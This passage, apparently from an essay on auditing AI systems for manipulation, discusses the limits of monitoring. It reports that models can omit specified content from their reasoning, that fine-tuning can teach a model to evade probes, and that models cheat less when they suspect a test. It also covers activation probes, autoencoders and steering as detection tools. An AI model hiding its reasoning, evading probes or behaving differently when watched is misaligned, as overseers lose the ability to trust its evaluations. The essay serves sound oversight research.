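Models may also have less need to write their plans down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. According to a news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Planning a guilt trip probably takes less reasoning than solving a competition maths problem, so the absence of a written plan is weak evidence that a model didn't have one.

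### Measuring activity inside the model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers instead of the text the model writes. The simplest kind is a logistic regression that uses activations in place of hand-picked features. Its training examples might be replies that a model wrote with and without instructions to deceive.

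*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) applied probes to a language model's activations as it read conversations in which one party tries to persuade another. The probes predicted whether the persuasion succeeded, what strategy the persuader used and what personality the other party had. They did about as well as prompting a language model, and better in some settings, with less compute. But none of these predictions was about the persuader's intent. The probes also worked only as text classifiers, because they examined the model reading the conversations and not the persuader.

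A probe on the assistant that writes the replies could provide more direct evidence, but it would still depend on the labels used to train it. If all the manipulative examples came from assistants instructed to manipulate, the probe might learn to recognise those instructions and miss a model that had learned to manipulate in training. It might also respond to the topic of manipulation and flag an assistant that was warning a customer about a scam. A useful test would therefore include both honest conversations about manipulation and kinds of manipulation absent from the probe's training data. Detectors trained on text lost accuracy on unfamiliar vulnerabilities, and probes could have the same problem.

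*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* reports that fine-tuning can teach a model to evade unseen probes when prompted to. This doesn't show that ordinary assistants evade probes, but a developer who used a probe's score as a penalty in training might teach a model to lower the score without changing its behaviour.

A probe detects only what it was built to detect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a more open-ended tool that turns activations into readable text. If an assistant recommended the voucher in a neutral tone, such a tool might produce text about the customer's debts or the sales target. This would be a useful lead, but the text could be wrong, and even an accurate mention of the debts might reflect sympathy rather than manipulative intent. An auditor could follow up by removing the debts from the conversation and rerunning it.

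### When a model suspects a test

Reruns, probes and benchmarks are less informative if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, 凤凰网科技 reports. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it.

Anthropic looked for signs that suspecting a test affected what the model did. A language model with access to readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity scored transcripts of its behaviour from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. It gave 43% of the transcripts at least a 6, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed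 the model's behaviour. The awareness might have made the model more careful, or made it treat harmful actions as harmless because nobody real was involved, as Mythos 5 often did in the simulated attacks.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on one task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the older Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, who chose a line that had seemed especially revealing in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

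If models also behave better when they recognise a test of manipulation, a low score could partly reflect that recognition. Many of these tests would be easy to recognise, because a real customer rarely explains in one tidy sentence that money is extremely tight and then asks about exactly two options. An auditor could make the test less obvious by starting from real conversations, with the customers' permission, and changing as little as possible.

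Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, partly because a model can detect a possible test without mentioning it in its output. Evaluators with this access can use *steering*, which changes a model's activations directly. If weakening the activations associated with being tested made the assistant push the voucher more often, its original score would have been too favourable.
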